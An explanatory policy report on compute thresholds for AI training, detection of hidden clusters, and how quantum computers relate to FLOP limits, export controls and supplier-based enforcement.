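If Colossus 2 used all its chips for one training run at 40% utilisation, it would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five hours and the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days. At the same utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, near the limit of satellite detection, would need 29 days to reach the European threshold and about 290 days to reach the American one.

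Some proposed treaties would ban AI training that uses more than a fixed amount of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four of them, with limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4's estimated training compute is above the 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ limits. Colossus 2 could exceed the 10²⁷ limit in about 20 days.

Two of the proposals would also ban computing clusters faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Satellites could probably find clusters of that size if nobody hid them. But the same proposals would require licences from 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 100 or 1,000 H100s, and a third proposal would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s. Enforcing those lower limits would depend on sales records and chip tracking.

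A FLOP count is a rough guide to risk, because a model's abilities also depend on its data and training methods. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only the total training FLOP would not be enough. The count is more useful for selecting models for closer study than for proving that a model is safe or dangerous.

### Quantum computations and FLOP thresholds

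A quantum computer performs gates on qubits, not arithmetic on decimal numbers, so it has no FLOP count. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 includes a method for converting quantum gates into the operations it counts. A regulator could try two conversions, but both give misleading results.

Counting each quantum operation as one FLOP would make every quantum program look tiny. Gidney's design for breaking an RSA-2048 key uses up to a million physical qubits and runs for up to a week, with a round of error correction every microsecond. If each qubit took part in ten operations per round, the total would be about 6 × 10¹⁸. That is less than a millionth of the European threshold, even though no known classical computer could finish the task in a reasonable time.

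The regulator could instead count the FLOP that a classical computer would need for the same task. This number changes whenever someone finds a better classical method, as happened with Sycamore's sampling task. Google originally estimated that the task would take Summit 10,000 years. At Summit's peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is hundreds of times the American threshold and far above the others. The later method ran for 15 hours on 512 GPUs. If each GPU ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it used at most about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is thousands of times below the American threshold.

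A more stable rule would count logical qubits and the logical operations they can perform without an error. Breaking RSA-2048 would take about 1,400 logical qubits and billions of operations. No comparable number exists for AI, because nobody has shown how a quantum computer could do a large part of training a leading model.

Existing laws would still cover the most plausible use of quantum computers in AI, which is to produce training data for a model that runs on GPUs. The GPUs' training operations would count toward the threshold as usual. If the quantum data made training much more efficient, a powerful model might stay below it, as it might after an improvement in algorithms. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as its test results or number of users.

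### Export controls on quantum computers

Export controls on quantum computers use qubit counts and error rates instead of FLOP. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, introduced the limits below in September 2024. They combine the number of working, connected physical qubits with the error rate of a C-NOT gate, a standard operation on two qubits.

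| Physical qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error rate is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or lower |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or lower |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or lower |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or lower |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or lower |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | any value |

The United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada have similar controls, and the European Union added quantum computers to its common export list in 2025. The American limits do not apply to annealers, so they do not cover D-Wave's machine with more than 5,000 qubits.

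The lowest limit, 34 qubits, is precautionary, because a classical computer can still simulate a machine of that size. A full description of 34 qubits takes about 17 billion numbers, which fit in the memory of one large server. Many existing quantum computers fall outside the controls because their error rates are too high. For example, a machine the size of Euro-Q-Exa, a 54-qubit computer at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre mentioned in Physics Today, would not be controlled if it had a typical error rate of 0.1% to 1%. Every design described here for breaking an RSA-2048 key has far more than 2,000 physical qubits, so exporting such a machine would require a licence whatever its error rate.

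Unlike a FLOP threshold, which applies to a single training computation, these export limits apply to a machine, whatever its owner plans to do with it. They cover only transfers to other countries or foreign nationals. They can slow a country that needs foreign equipment, but they don't help inspectors find a machine that a country has built for itself.

### Whether a quantum computer could be hidden

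According to Physics Today, Parker concluded from his 2023 work at RAND that a hostile actor would struggle to build and conceal a code-breaking quantum computer anytime soon. Parker and Vermeer expected that only states and large organisations could run one for a significant period. They estimated that it would draw 125 MW, about as much as 100,000 H100s and more than ten times the limit for satellite detection, so hiding one would be roughly as hard as hiding a large AI data centre.

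Newer designs would be much easier to hide. At RAND's power per qubit, Gidney's million-qubit machine would draw about 6 MW, which is below the 10 MW limit. The smallest cat-qubit design would draw about 140 kW at the same rate, and the million-qubit spin design would draw about 100 kW. A 100 kW machine uses as much power as about 100 H100s and would need no more cooling than many commercial buildings. If such a design worked, neither satellite images nor the size of its electricity bill would reveal it.

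A power meter would not help much either, because a superconducting or spin-qubit machine draws almost constant power. Methods like that of Kimpson and colleagues detect the rhythm of training, which such a machine doesn't have, and a steady load of 100 kW could also come from a cold store. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work would be more useful, since they don't depend on the size of the machine.

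A hidden quantum computer would threaten encryption much more than it would threaten limits on AI training. Its owner would still need a large number of ordinary chips to train a leading model, and inspectors could look for those in the usual way.

Quantum computers may be easier to control through their suppliers than through their power use. Superconducting machines need dilution refrigerators, and only a few companies, such as Bluefors in Finland, make large ones. The American export rules of 2024 already cover refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. RAND's 20-million-qubit machine would need about 4,810 refrigerators, and suppliers would be unlikely to miss an order that large. The smallest cat-qubit design would need only six, about as many as a large research laboratory might buy.

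Governments could track sales of helium-3, a scarce gas, but this has the same weakness. A small machine would need only one modest purchase, and the spin-qubit design might need little or none. That design works at about 1 kelvin, so its main refrigerator could also fall outside the 0.1-kelvin rule, although the same regulations cover some coolers it might use for its warmer stages.

The spin-qubit machine would still need 750 signal instruments and a special chip with a million qubits. Few factories could make such a chip, so its manufacturer might be the best point of control. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines need no dilution refrigerators, but they need stabilised lasers and precise optical equipment. Both have many other scientific and industrial uses, so a suspicious order would be harder to recognise.

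These ideas are much more speculative than the controls on AI chips, which have an established supply chain that governments can inspect. Nobody has built a code-breaking quantum computer, so nobody knows which parts it will need or which companies will make them. A control on refrigerators for quantum computers could become irrelevant if another type of qubit succeeds, and in the meantime it would burden the many laboratories that use the same equipment for other research.
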